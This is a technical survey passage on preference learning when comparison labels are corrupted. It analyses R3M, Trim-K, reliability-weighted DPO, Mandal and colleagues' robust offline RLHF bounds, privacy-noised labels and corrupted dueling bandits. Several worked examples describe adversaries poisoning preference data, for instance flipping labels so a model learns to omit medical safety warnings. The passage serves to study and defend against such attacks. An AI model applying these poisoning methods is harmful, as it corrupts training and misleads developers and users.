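For a fixed reward gap, the best offset has a simple formula. Raising δ reduces the first term at the rate 1 − σ(Δ + δ) and increases the penalty at the rate λ. A larger offset therefore pays for itself only while the recorded result has a probability below 1 − λ. The best offset raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ, if it was lower, which gives

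δ = max{0, log(1/λ − 1) − Δ}.

The next update of the reward model uses this offset. The pull of a comparison on its reward gap is 1 − σ(Δ + δ), which equals λ when the offset is positive. When the offset is zero, the pull is 1 − σ(Δ), which is at most λ. R3M therefore caps the pull of every comparison at λ.

For λ = 0.1, the cap applies and the offset is positive whenever the recorded winner's lead is below log 9, or about 2.20. A positive offset is therefore poor evidence of a false label at this setting, because even a label that the model considers 80% likely to be correct gets one. With λ = 0.75, only labels with a model probability below 25% get an offset. Bukharin and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 on simulated robots and from 0.65 to 0.85 on text summaries. They chose 0.1 in 7 of the 27 robot settings.

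A low cap also distorts the size of the gap. In an uncorrupted 95–5 record, it weakens the five losses more than the wins, so the fitted gap rises from 2.94 to 3.19 for λ = 0.75 and to 5.24 for λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, even a 54–46 record produces a gap of 2.37, while at 50–50 every gap between −2.20 and 2.20 fits equally well. Inflated gaps may do little harm to a robot that only has to maximize its reward, but in the DPO version of R3M, a larger gap moves the policy further from the reference.

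Unlike trimming, R3M never removes a comparison's influence completely. A false label still pulls on the reward with strength λ, however implausible it is, so enough false labels on the same point can move the reward by any amount.

A developer can learn more from the same kind of offset when the false label is a rating. Suppose the reward model predicts 8.5 and the recorded rating is 85. With the usual squared loss and λ = 1, the best offset is 75.5, close to the actual error of 76.5, and it reduces the pull from 76.5 to 1. For a comparison, the offset shows only how strongly the model disagrees with the label. It can't measure the size of the error, because every false label is wrong by the same amount, one reversal. Luo and colleagues similarly note that the older theory of robust regression estimates such case-by-case corrections from a continuous residual, not from a single yes-or-no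 answer. In their simulations with flips on clear-cut pairs only, L1 offsets flagged 99% of the flips but also 35% of the honest comparisons, while trimming flagged 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the honest comparisons.

### What the R3M theorem covers

The R3M theorem concerns a finite table of prompts and answers with M entries, each with its own reward. Of the n comparisons, s have a nonzero true offset, and none of these offsets is larger than a constant C. The rewards have a limited size too. With λ = 1/n, Bukharin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared error of the reward gaps over the compared pairs is at most

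(4/γ²) · (4s + C₀M)/n,

where C₀ is a constant and γ is the slope bound for the range of gaps that can occur once offsets are included. The bound also covers the average squared error of the estimated offsets.

If s is no larger than M, the error shrinks at the same rate as it would with clean data. But if a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound never falls below 16ε/γ², which is at least 256ε because γ is at most one quarter. For 1% corruption, the bound allows a typical error of 1.6 in a reward gap, however much data the developer collects. The bound can approach zero only if the corrupted share shrinks as the dataset grows, for example from 100 labels in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. The limit C also excludes raters who always vote for the worse answer, because only an infinite offset makes a vote certain.

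A more basic problem is that the theorem's choice of λ = 1/n, as printed, sets every offset to zero, which leaves ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem averages the loss over all n comparisons, so raising one offset reduces the loss at the rate (1 − σ(Δ + δ))/n, which is always below 1/n, but increases the penalty at the rate 1/n. The formula for the best offset uses the loss of a single comparison without dividing by n, so the theorem's choice corresponds to λ = 1 in that formula. The cap on each comparison's pull is then 1, which the pull never reaches.

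Changing a constant probably wouldn't fix this error. The proof requires λ to be at least as large as every comparison's pull under the fitted model, evaluated at the true offsets. A single honest upset already has a pull above one half in the units of the offset formula, so the proof can't justify the cap of 0.1 that Bukharin and colleagues often used.

If this reading is right, the theorem shows that ordinary maximum likelihood tolerates a small number of corrupted labels, which makes sense because one flip has a limited effect on the gradient. It gives no reason to prefer R3M. It also doesn't show that the offsets find false labels, since setting them all to zero gives a small average error whenever nearly all the true offsets are zero. R3M may still work well with other values of λ, but the evidence for that would have to come from experiments.

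### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Trimming and R3M both miss a false label that agrees with the fitted model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* avoids this by scoring each pair without using its label. The impact score, β‖v‖, is the length of the gradient shift that a flip would cause in log-linear DPO. Trim-K removes the K highest-scoring pairs and trains on the rest. An attacker who only reverses labels can't influence which pairs Trim-K removes, because a flip changes the sign of v but not its length.

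The developer must supply an upper bound K on the number of flips. The guarantee fails if K is too low, and Trim-K discards more good data than necessary if K is too high.

The analysis compares two gradients at the same weights: the one that Trim-K uses on the corrupted data, and the one that ordinary DPO would use on all the data with clean labels. The difference has two parts. The clean bias is the change that comes from removing K pairs even if every label is correct. The surviving attack is the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. Let T be the sum of the K highest scores and u the next highest score. The difference is then at most

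(Ku + T)/N + Ku/(N − K),

with the clean bias bounded by the first term and the surviving attack by the second.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, K is 50, the 50 highest scores are 1.8 and the rest are 0.5. Without a defence, an attacker with 50 flips can shift the average gradient by up to 50 × 1.8/1,000 = 0.09. After trimming, the remaining flips can shift it by at most 50 × 0.5/950 = 0.026. But the bound on the clean bias is 0.115, which brings the total bound to 0.141, worse than the 0.09 without a defence.

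This holds beyond the example. An attack's effect on ordinary DPO is at most T/N, and the bound for Trim-K contains T/N plus other positive terms, so a bound written in terms of the scores alone can never show that trimming helps. The actual clean bias may be much smaller. It equals K/N times the difference between the average gradients of the kept and the removed pairs, so it is close to zero if training on either group would change the policy in the same way. In the example, Trim-K has the better bound if the length of this difference is below about 1.27, out of a possible 2.3. The paper therefore says that its theorem doesn't rank the methods.

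Trimming also discards information, because the learner learns the most from pairs with long feature differences. The 50 removed pairs make up 5% of the data but 41% of the total squared length of the feature differences, which determines how precisely the learner can estimate the weights. If they are the only pairs that differ in some feature, the learner can't learn anything about that feature.

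To turn the bound on gradients into a bound on weights, the paper assumes that all weights reached in training, on clean or attacked data, stay within a distance R of the reference policy's weights. This keeps the slope of the logistic link from getting too close to zero. If the kept pairs also test every direction in which the weights move, the loss has some minimum curvature μ. After any number of training steps, the weights from Trim-K on attacked data and from ordinary DPO on clean data then differ by at most the gradient bound divided by μ.

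Trim-K doesn't force the weights to stay in the region, although starting at the reference and stopping early makes the assumption plausible. A small μ is a bigger problem. The paper's main experiment uses 384 features. If the kept pairs in the example had that many, μ could be at most 0.25 × 0.5²/384, or about 0.00016, and the surviving attack alone would give a bound of about 160. Two points in the region are at most 2R apart anyway, and a larger R makes μ even smaller, so no choice of R makes the bound informative in this example. The paper proposes adding a penalty on the squared distance from the reference, which raises the curvature but also moves the result away from that of clean DPO.

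Soft-Trim-K reduces the weight of the K pairs instead of removing them. The pair with rank r, counted from the highest score, gets the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

if r is at most K, and 1 otherwise. A small τ gives nearly the same result as Trim-K, and a very large one gives ordinary DPO. With K = 50 and τ = 25, the weights rise from 0.14 for the highest-ranked pair to 0.96 for the fiftieth. Together these 50 pairs count as much as 21 ordinary ones. In the running example the surviving attack can now reach 0.042, between the 0.026 of Trim-K and the 0.09 of ordinary DPO.

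Neither version helps if all the pairs have about the same score. In that case, Trim-K removes K pairs more or less arbitrarily, and a given number of flips among the remaining pairs affects the average slightly more.

### Weights that can reverse a label

A label that is certainly false is still informative, because its opposite is true. Reliability-weighted DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, can use this information. It gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded result as

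wp + (1 − w)(1 − p),

where p is the probability under the Bradley-Terry model. A weight of 1 means full trust, one half makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 treats the recorded loser as the winner.

Without a penalty for changing the weights, each comparison would get whatever weight agreed best with the model, and no label could ever correct the model. Luo and colleagues therefore penalize every weight below 1. The penalty grows more and more slowly as the weight falls and stops growing at a saturation weight w_sat, so lowering the weight further, even enough to reverse the label completely, adds no penalty.

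Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit and all weights at 1, and then repeats three steps:

1. Divide each recorded winner's lead Δ by a robust measure of how widely the leads vary across the dataset. Call the result z. It is negative when the model disagrees with the label.
2. Update the weights. If z is positive, w becomes 1. Otherwise, with p = σ(z), it becomes the smaller of 1 and (1 − p)/(1 − 2p) · ψ/(1 + ψ). Here ψ is the slope of the charge, which starts at e^c − 1 and falls to zero as the old weight falls to w_sat.
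3. Train the policy with the new weights, using the original leads.

The developer chooses w_sat and the cut c, but doesn't need to know the flip rate. The first update lowers only the weights of comparisons with z below −c. Dividing by the typical variation keeps the number of suspect comparisons from growing merely because the policy becomes more confident during training.

The next table shows repeated weight updates with the policy held fixed, using c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3, one of the settings in the paper.

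| z | σ(z) | Weight after one update | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 31% | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 18% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| −2.5 | 8% | 0.69 | 0 |

Mild disagreement doesn't change the weight, and moderate disagreement lowers it to a stable value. With strong disagreement the weight keeps falling, because each reduction makes the next one easier. In the last row it drops below 0.3 at the eighth update and becomes 0 at the ninth. With these settings, reversal begins when z is below about −1.87. The language-model tests use c = 0.85 and w_sat = 0.005. The weights then never fall below one half, so the method discounts labels but doesn't reverse any.

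For linear rewards, Luo and colleagues prove that the method can find the direction of the true weights and flag nearly all flipped labels, even when a fixed share of the labels is flipped. But the initial DPO fit must already point in nearly the right direction, and the reward gaps must grow faster than log n, where n is the number of comparisons. The second condition means that raters honestly choose the lower-reward response less and less often as n grows, but real raters don't become more consistent just because a developer collects more data.

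The gaps must grow with the size of the dataset because honest upsets look exactly like flips. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons that all have a gap of log 10,000, or about 9.2, would contain about one honest upset on average. Smaller gaps would produce more, and no method could find every flip without also flagging some honest comparisons. The main theorems also require a smaller cut than any used in the experiments. A separate result covers c = 1 with w_sat = 0.3, if the weight update runs until it settles, but it doesn't cover the language-model setting. The theorems don't show that repeating the three steps improves the direction, since the error bound grows with each round.

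### How coordinated flips make honest comparisons look false

Suppose 180 comparisons test whether an answer is up to date, and the up-to-date answer wins 162 of them. Another 20 test whether a medical answer includes a safety warning, and the answer with the warning wins 18. An adversary reverses 16 of these 18 wins, which is 8% of all the labels. The answer with the warning now wins only 2 of the 20 comparisons, and a model fitted without any correction scores answers without a warning 2.20 higher in log-odds.

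Twenty honest labels now disagree with the model: 18 votes for outdated answers and the two remaining votes for warnings. The model gives each of these a probability of 10%. The 16 false labels all agree with the model, which gives each a probability of 90%.

Every method that looks for a poor fit therefore suspects the wrong comparisons:

- Trimmed maximum likelihood with ε = 0.08 removes 16 honest labels and no false ones. The set with the highest likelihood leaves out 16 votes for outdated answers. The gap in favour of up-to-date answers rises from 2.20 to 4.39, and the lead of answers without warnings stays at 2.20. A better search wouldn't help, because this is the true optimum.
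- R3M with λ = 0.75 gives offsets only to the 20 honest labels. The lead of answers without warnings grows to 2.40.
- Reliability-weighted DPO needs some variation in the leads to standardize them. If the measure of variation were 1, both honest votes for warnings would have z = −2.20, and with c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3 the method would reverse them. The record would become 0–20.

Trim-K's effect depends on the features. If a warning changes the features more than an update does, Trim-K with K = 20 removes all 20 comparisons about warnings. DPO then has no data for training the policy to give warnings more or less often, so the policy doesn't learn that people want them. With K = 16, four of these comparisons remain, and on average about three of them are false. If a warning changes the features less than an update does, Trim-K removes only comparisons about outdated answers, and the attack succeeds.

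The adversary needed few flips because few comparisons tested for warnings. But flips can mislead a fit-based method even when the data cover every feature well. Luo and colleagues consider a case in which the flipped comparisons are exactly those that the true weights and some other set of weights rank differently. If raters rarely make mistakes, nearly all the labels then match the other set. These labels pull ordinary DPO towards that set, and reliability-weighted DPO, which starts from the DPO fit, stays near it. If feature differences point equally often in all directions and the two sets of weights are 30 degrees apart, they rank one comparison in six differently, and an adversary could create this pattern by reversing those labels.

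The two approaches also have different drawbacks when there is no attack. A fit-based method discounts honest upsets, including the votes of people who sincerely hold a minority view. It is most useful against scattered mistakes on clear-cut pairs, where the many correct labels make the few false ones easy to spot. Trim-K removes some of the most informative comparisons whether or not their labels are correct, and it leaves scattered mistakes on low-scoring pairs in place.

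No method could recover the preference for warnings from these 200 labels alone, because honest raters who dislike warnings could have produced the same 2–18 record. A developer would need other evidence, such as a few new comparisons by trusted raters or records of who cast the 18 votes.

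## Guarantees for a policy learned from a fixed corrupted dataset

In the example about safety warnings, 16 reversed labels out of 200 hid what people wanted. A learner that allows for 8% false labels can treat the question as open. It can learn to give up-to-date answers, which the data clearly support, and leave the frequency of warnings unchanged. Mandal and colleagues present an algorithm that allows for false labels in this way, and prove limits on how much reward the resulting policy can lose.

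The setting includes tasks with several steps, such as a conversation. Raters compare two trajectories, each a sequence of H situations and actions. A single answer to a prompt is the case H = 1. A trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Each step has d features, and both its reward and the probabilities of the next situation are linear in these features. The attacker may alter a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the trajectories themselves.

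### Cleaning the features before fitting the reward

Trimmed maximum likelihood can't handle rewritten outputs by itself, so the algorithm first looks for suspicious feature differences. Whether a difference is suspicious depends on how much honest pairs typically differ in that feature. A difference of 0.5 is ordinary if they typically differ by 0.5, but suspicious if they typically differ by 0.01. Whitening rescales the features so that honest differences vary by about one unit in every direction. The suspicious difference is then 50 units long, and a filter can find it.

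Whitening requires the covariance matrix of the differences, a measure of how they vary in each direction, and the attacker can distort that too. Suppose the false comparisons differ by 0.5 in a feature where the rest differ by 0.01. If 1% are false, the ordinary standard deviation rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the false differences are only 10 units long after whitening. If 10% are false, they are about three units long and no longer look unusual.

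A robust covariance estimate prevents this, but the theorem that Mandal and colleagues use for it requires features with thin tails and a number of comparisons polynomial in d^t, where t is about log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01 and 100 features, d^t is more than a billion.

The trimmed fit handles the false labels that remain after the filter. When H is greater than 1, a learner with a correct reward can still choose a bad policy, because altered trajectories can mislead it about the consequences of its actions. For example, if an attacker edits conversations so that users always thank the chatbot after a rude reply, a learner that correctly values thanks might choose to be rude. The algorithm therefore computes the policy with a corruption-robust method for offline reinforcement learning.

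### Planning for the worst plausible reward

If the comparisons test every feature well, the fitted reward is close to the true one and the learner can simply maximize it. Otherwise, very different rewards may fit about equally well. The algorithm collects them in a confidence set, which contains all weights whose average log-likelihood per comparison is at most

6εH√d + (2d/N)·log(HN/δ)

below that of the fitted weights. Here N is the number of comparisons and δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. The second term allows for chance and shrinks as N grows. The first allows for corruption and stays the same.

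The learner then scores each policy by its advantage over a reference policy under the least favourable reward in the set, and picks the policy with the highest score. Researchers call this pessimism. The score has to be relative to a reference because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant.

In the warning example, the corrupted record is 2–18 against warnings, and the honest one was 18–2. On the corrupted record, the log-likelihoods of rewards of −2.20 and +2.20 for a warning differ by 16 × 2.20 = 35. Sixteen reversals can produce exactly this difference, so a confidence set that allows for them must contain both rewards. A policy that gives more warnings than the reference does worse than the reference if the reward is −2.20, and a policy that gives fewer does worse if it is +2.20. The policy with the best worst case therefore gives as many warnings as the reference. Up-to-date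 answers won 162 of 180 comparisons, so their honest record could have been anything from 146–34 to 178–2. Every plausible reward for them is positive, and the policy can safely give more of them.

### Three guarantees and their coverage assumptions

Uniform coverage means that the comparisons test every direction of feature space, and ξ measures how well they test the worst-covered direction. In the example, 90% of the comparisons test whether an answer is up to date and 10% test for warnings, so ξ is 0.1.

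The relative condition number α is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the mean squared difference between the target and reference policies' outputs to the mean squared difference between the outputs compared in the dataset. It therefore depends only on directions in which the two policies differ. If the target differs from the reference only in giving up-to-date answers, α is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, and it stays finite even if no compared outputs differed by a warning. If the two policies' answers always differ, but only by a warning, α is 10.

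The generalized coverage ratio ν depends on the target policy's average features and grows faster than a ratio of mean squares as the data become thinner. Suppose a feature, uncorrelated with the others, has a mean square of 0.01 in the data. If it is always 0.2 under the target policy, it adds (0.2/0.01)² = 400 to ν, while the corresponding ratio of mean squares is 0.2²/0.01 = 4. If it is +0.2 in half of the target policy's outputs and −0.2 in the other half, it adds nothing to ν, but the ratio is still 4. Mandal and colleagues note that the two assumptions are not directly comparable.

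The bounds on the suboptimality gap below leave out constants and logarithms. Here κ is the slope bound, whereas in the paper it is the reciprocal of that bound.

| Coverage assumption | Bound | Power of ε | Its value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ξ | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε^(1−o(1)) | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.01 |
| Relative condition number, α | H²d√(αε)/κ + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
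| Generalized coverage ratio, ν | νH²d^(3/2)√ε/κ | √ε | 0.1 |

The value of 0.01 in the first row is too optimistic. The expression ε^(1−o(1)) stands for ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), which approaches ε very slowly. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.086, slightly better than √ε = 0.1, and for ε above about 0.018 it is worse than √ε.

The fourth root comes from the way the algorithm searches the confidence set. To find the least favourable reward, it needs the slope of the best achievable value with respect to the reward weights, but the robust learner returns only approximate values. The algorithm therefore estimates the slope by shifting the weights slightly and dividing the change in value by the size of the shift. If the values have errors of size f, dividing by a small shift magnifies those errors, while a large shift approximates the local slope poorly. The best shift size leaves an error of order √f. Since f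 is of order √ε, the final error is of order ε^(1/4).

This search also takes on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs of the robust learner, and the theorem requires that many comparisons too. For single answers with ten features and ε = 0.01, that is 100 billion. Mandal and colleagues obtain the √ε bound with a different robust learner that returns slopes directly, which cuts the number of runs to order 1/ε for a given ν. This bound still assumes a finite relative condition number for the differences between outputs. The generalized ratio replaces the condition number only for the outputs themselves.

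The uniform-coverage bound also leaves out a factor. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, found a reversed inequality in an earlier version of the proof and showed that correcting it introduces a factor of 1/κ. Mandal and colleagues' July 2026 revision includes a factor of e^(2L) in the theorem but not in the summary table. Here L is the largest length of a trajectory's feature vector. In their linear model L is √H, where H is the number of steps, so the factor is about 560 for ten steps. The revised proof assumes reward gaps are at most L, but other parts of the paper allow trajectory rewards of up to H√d, so the factor may need to be larger.

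With one step, ten features, rewards between −1 and 1 and the best possible coverage (ξ = 0.4), no policy can lose more than 2. At ε = 0.01, the first bound is 0.10 if ε^(1−o(1)) is read as ε, 0.89 with the exact expression, and 6.6 if the factor e^(2L) is also included. With α = ν = 1, the other two bounds are 11 and 30. All three bounds leave out constants, so they are useful for seeing how the damage grows but not as guarantees for a particular dataset.

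The bounds worsen quickly as tasks get longer, since doubling the number of steps multiplies H³ by eight and H² by four. Part of their dependence on the number of features comes through ξ, which can't exceed 4/(d√H) because feature vectors have limited length. The uniform-coverage theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε, so at 1% corruption it can't apply to single answers with more than 80 features, or to 16-step trajectories with more than 20 features per step.

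### Why more data cannot remove the error

All three bounds stay above zero however large N becomes, and no better algorithm could change that. Suppose a share s of the comparisons is between two answers, X and Y, and the others give no information about which is better. Either X or Y has the higher reward, by Δ in both cases, and honest raters choose the better answer with probability p = σ(Δ).

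If X is better, the adversary turns a random fraction (p − ½)/p of X's wins into losses. If Y is better, the adversary does the same to Y's wins. In both cases the recorded labels are independent fair coin flips, so the two datasets have the same distribution and no algorithm can tell them apart. In at least one case, the learner must choose the worse answer at least half the time and so lose at least Δ/2.

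The adversary alters a share s(p − ½) of the dataset on average. If it can corrupt a fraction ε, it can hide any preference up to p = ½ + ε/s, apart from a small allowance for random variation that shrinks as N grows. The next table shows the results for ε = 0.01.

| Share of comparisons between X and Y | Largest win rate the adversary can hide | Reward gap | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
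| 10% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 2.5% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 |

For small gaps the loss is about 2ε/s, so it is proportional to the corrupted fraction and inversely proportional to coverage. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this loss, because the number of labels the adversary can reverse grows with the dataset. Random flips at a known rate do not impose this lower limit on the loss, because the learner can subtract their average effect.

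Under a bounded relative condition number, the minimum loss can be higher. Suppose 1% of the comparisons test how much safety advice an answer contains. The two answers in each of these comparisons differ by 1 in this feature, whose true weight is either +1 or −1. Raters then choose the better answer 73% of the time, so the adversary can hide the sign of the weight by altering less than a quarter of these comparisons. Suppose also that the target policy gives 0.1 more advice than the reference on every prompt, or 0.1 less if the weight is negative. Its relative condition number is only 0.1²/0.01 = 1. The learner can't tell which target is right, so it must lose at least 0.1 against one of them. With a share ε of the comparisons and a shift of √ε, the same argument gives a loss of √ε. This suggests that √ε is the best possible rate under this assumption, although Zhou and colleagues cite only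 a lower bound of order ε, taken from work on numerical rewards.

### What the comparison format adds

For their first two bounds, Mandal and colleagues use R-LSVI, a robust learner designed for corrupted numerical rewards. With such rewards and enough data, its error is of order H³ε/ξ under uniform coverage and H²d√(αε) under a bounded relative condition number. Both terms reappear in the bounds for comparisons, and any additional terms come from having to infer the reward.

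Part of this error is due to the algorithm. For single answers and an attacker who can alter labels but not outputs, Zhou and colleagues obtain √ε instead of ε^(1/4) under a bounded relative condition number, and they don't need trimming. If the feature differences have length at most 1, altering a fraction ε of the labels shifts the average gradient by at most ε. With uniform coverage and enough data, the loss has a curvature of at least κξ/2 in every direction. The weights found by ordinary maximum likelihood are therefore off by at most 2ε/(κξ), plus an error from chance that shrinks as 1/√N. With ε = 0.01, κ = 0.105 and ξ = 0.1, the first term is 1.9. If the attacker could also rewrite outputs, the argument would fail because the false comparisons could distort the curvature too.

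The dependence on the slope κ comes from the comparison format itself. Suppose half of the comparisons are between X and a poor answer Z, and the other half are between Y and Z. One of X and Y beats Z 97% of the time, and the other beats Z 95% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can lower the higher win rate to 95%, which hides which answer is better. The gap between X and Y is 0.53, so the learner loses at least 0.27. If the win rates were 52% and 50%, the adversary could still hide the difference, but the loss would be only 0.04. With ratings from 0 to 1, half of them for each answer, the adversary can hide a difference in average rating of at most 0.02 at any level of quality, so the learner loses 0.01 on the rating scale. A better algorithm for comparisons can't avoid the larger loss for lopsided pairs, but including more close pairs in the dataset can.

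A learner with numerical rewards needs data that covers the outputs the target policy produces. A learner with comparisons also needs pairs whose answers differ in the relevant features. If both answers in every pair contain a warning, the dataset covers answers with warnings but has no information about whether people want warnings.

DPO has a stricter coverage requirement because it has no confidence set and can't use pessimism. Zhou and colleagues' bound requires the relative condition number to be finite for every policy in the class, not just the target policy. They cite a result that standard DPO can't avoid this kind of dependence.

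### Labels randomized for privacy

Some wrong labels are deliberate but not malicious. A rater who doesn't want to reveal an opinion can use randomized response, which reverses the answer with a known probability q before anyone else sees it. This gives local differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a recorded label reveals about the true one. A smaller privacy parameter means stronger protection but requires a higher q, which is 0.27 for a parameter of 1 and 0.38 for a parameter of 0.5.

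Because q is known, the learner can undo the average effect of the random flips with the rDPO loss or its equivalent for reward models. Zhou and colleagues study the case where an adversary also reverses labels. In their bounds, the error from corruption is 1/(1 − 2q) times as large when the adversary acts after the random flips as when the adversary acts before them.

For example, suppose the true win rate is 90% and the randomization flips each label with probability q = 0.38, so that the recorded win rate is about 60%. An adversary who then changes 1% of all labels from wins to losses lowers the recorded rate by one percentage point. Correcting for the flips divides that drop by 1 − 2q, or 0.24, so the corrected rate falls by about four points, to 86%. If the adversary had changed the same number of true answers before the randomization, the corrected rate would have been 89%. The correction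 magnifies the effect of false labels in both cases, but the randomization first reduces the effect of those already in the data.

Even without an adversary, a developer needs about 17 times as many comparisons to get the same bound when labels are flipped at random with q = 0.38. For log-linear policies, Zhou and colleagues prove that rDPO's error from such flips shrinks as 1/√N even in the general case where Chowdhury and colleagues had proved only a rate of N^(−1/4).

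They also fine-tuned GPT2-large, a small language model, on about 1,700 synthetic comparisons of financial advice, with 10% corruption. A larger model judged its outputs against those from before preference training. With a privacy parameter of 0.5, rDPO won 64.4% of the time when the corruption came before the privacy noise and 58.6% when it came after. With a parameter of 1, the figures were 69.6% and 65.4%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about 5 points across training runs. The false labels were chosen at random, so this didn't test rDPO against an adversary. The procedure also left more labels wrong when the corruption came last, about 44% against 40% at the stronger privacy setting, which may explain some of the difference.

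*SquareχPO* (2025) considers the same two orders of label corruption and privacy protection. It also considers central privacy, in which the learner receives the raw labels and protects only what it publishes, so the labels can only be corrupted before the protection is applied. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) covers both offline and online learning.

### Several agents with different preferences

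*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents with their own rewards, such as autonomous vehicles that share a road. Each comparison has one label per agent, and the attacker may alter a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way. Usually no policy is best for every agent, so the paper measures success by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

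Data about an equilibrium alone can't establish that it is one, because the learner also has to know that no agent would gain by deviating. The weaker of the two coverage assumptions therefore requires data on an equilibrium and on everything that can happen when a single agent departs from it. With n agents, the part of the bound due to corruption is then of order

(1/√C_R + 1/√C_P) · H^(5/2) n d^(3/4) √ε,

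where C_R measures how well the data cover differences between trajectories and C_P how well they cover the steps themselves. Under uniform coverage the dependence on ε improves to ε^(1−o(1)), as with one agent. The bounds show no slope factor, although they rely on the same kind of trimmed fit, so they probably need one too.

The algorithms behind these two results are impractical because they search through all joint policies, and finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a joint plan at random and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The error is still of order √ε, plus a term that shrinks with more computing time. The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial.

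Like Mandal and colleagues, they assume that rewards are linear in known features, so their guarantees don't extend to a reward model that learns its own features from the corrupted comparisons, as neural networks do. They know of no corruption-robust maximum-likelihood method beyond generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

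## Choosing among a fixed set of options by corrupted duels

In online learning, unlike with a fixed dataset, false labels can change which outputs raters compare, because the learner uses each result to decide what to compare next. A few early flipped labels may make it stop showing the best option, and it then gets no further evidence about that option.

Suppose a developer uses duels to find out which of ten versions of a chatbot users like best. The general problem has K options and T rounds.

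### What a duel costs and what it teaches

When an ordinary bandit learner shows its best option, it incurs no regret and gets another rating, which improves its estimate of that option. In a duel, both options count towards regret. A duel of the best option against itself adds no regret but provides no information, so every informative duel includes at least one inferior option.

An option's margin is the best option's chance of beating it minus one half. If the best chatbot beats each of the others 60% of the time, the others each have a margin of 0.1 and the best has a margin of 0. Saha and Gaillard measure the regret of a duel by averaging the margins of the two options shown, so a duel between the best chatbot and another has a regret of 0.05, and a duel between two inferior chatbots has a regret of 0.1.

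The useless self-duel doesn't make learning much slower. Telling a 60% win rate from 50% takes a number of duels proportional to 1/m², and each duel adds m/2 to the regret, so ruling out one inferior option adds regret proportional to 1/m. An ordinary bandit learner also has to show each inferior option about 1/m² times, where m is now the best option's lead in average rating, so its regret per inferior option is proportional to 1/m too.

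Duels between two inferior options are a bigger problem. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) point out in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* that these duels add regret but may reveal nothing about which option beats all the others. With ten chatbots, for example, only nine of the 45 possible pairs include the best one.

Self-duels also remove a safeguard against false feedback. If someone inflates the ratings of a poor option, an ordinary bandit learner will show it more often, collect honest ratings and eventually correct the mistake. A duelling learner that has settled on a poor option and compares it only with itself gets no information about how it ranks against the others, so it never corrects the mistake.

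Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, distinguishes strong regret, which counts both options in a duel, from weak regret, which counts only the better one. Weak regret is more lenient and suits applications where the user can ignore the worse option. The learner can then keep its current favourite in one slot and test challengers in the other, which adds no weak regret as long as the favourite is the best option. Hilgendorf cites an algorithm whose expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, provided that one option beats all the others. The results on corruption below all concern strong regret.

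### When no option is best

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the option with the highest reward beats every other option more than half the time. Without a reward behind the choices, there may be no such option. Suppose users prefer chatbot A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. Different definitions of the winner then give different answers:

- There is no Condorcet winner, because no chatbot beats both of the others more than half the time.
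- The Borda winner has the best chance against a randomly chosen opponent. A wins 60% of its duels with the other two on average, C wins 55% and B wins 35%, so A is the Borda winner, although most users prefer C to A.
- The von Neumann winner is a random mixture that shows A one time in seven, B two times in seven and C four times in seven. It wins exactly half its duels against each chatbot.

The Borda winner depends on which other options are available. If the developer adds an exact copy of A, C's average rises to 60% and A's falls to 57%, so C becomes the Borda winner. Someone who can submit near-duplicates could therefore change the winner without reversing any labels. The von Neumann winner doesn't have this weakness, since A and its copy would split A's one-in-seven chance.

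Hilgendorf proves a bound of order √(KT log K) on weak regret against the Borda winner, which holds even if an adversary chooses every result. This bound is much weaker than one that grows with log T. Both Agarwal and colleagues and Saha and Gaillard get logarithmic growth when the number of flipped results is limited, but they assume that a Condorcet winner exists.

### How a few early flips remove the best option

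Elimination algorithms discard an option once the evidence against it is strong enough. Saha and Gaillard describe a simple one, which discards an option if its recorded win rate against some other option falls below 50% by more than

√(log(Kt/δ)/n),

where n is the number of duels between the two, t is the number of rounds so far and δ is the accepted probability of error.

If the better of two chatbots wins 60% of their duels and δ is 1%, the algorithm needs about 1,240 duels on clean data to discard the worse one, with a total regret of about 62. An adversary can reverse this result by turning a random third of the better chatbot's wins into losses, which lowers its recorded win rate to 40%. After about 1,240 duels and 250 flips, the algorithm discards the better chatbot and pairs the worse one with itself from then on. Without any more flips, the regret reaches almost 100,000 over a million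 rounds.

Agarwal and colleagues show that a number of flips proportional to (log T)/m is enough to do this to two well-known elimination algorithms, Interleaved Filter and Beat-the-Mean. Flips also defeat two algorithms that never discard an option permanently. Both choose the next pair by a fixed rule based on past results, so an adversary can predict the pair even if it must commit before the pair is chosen.

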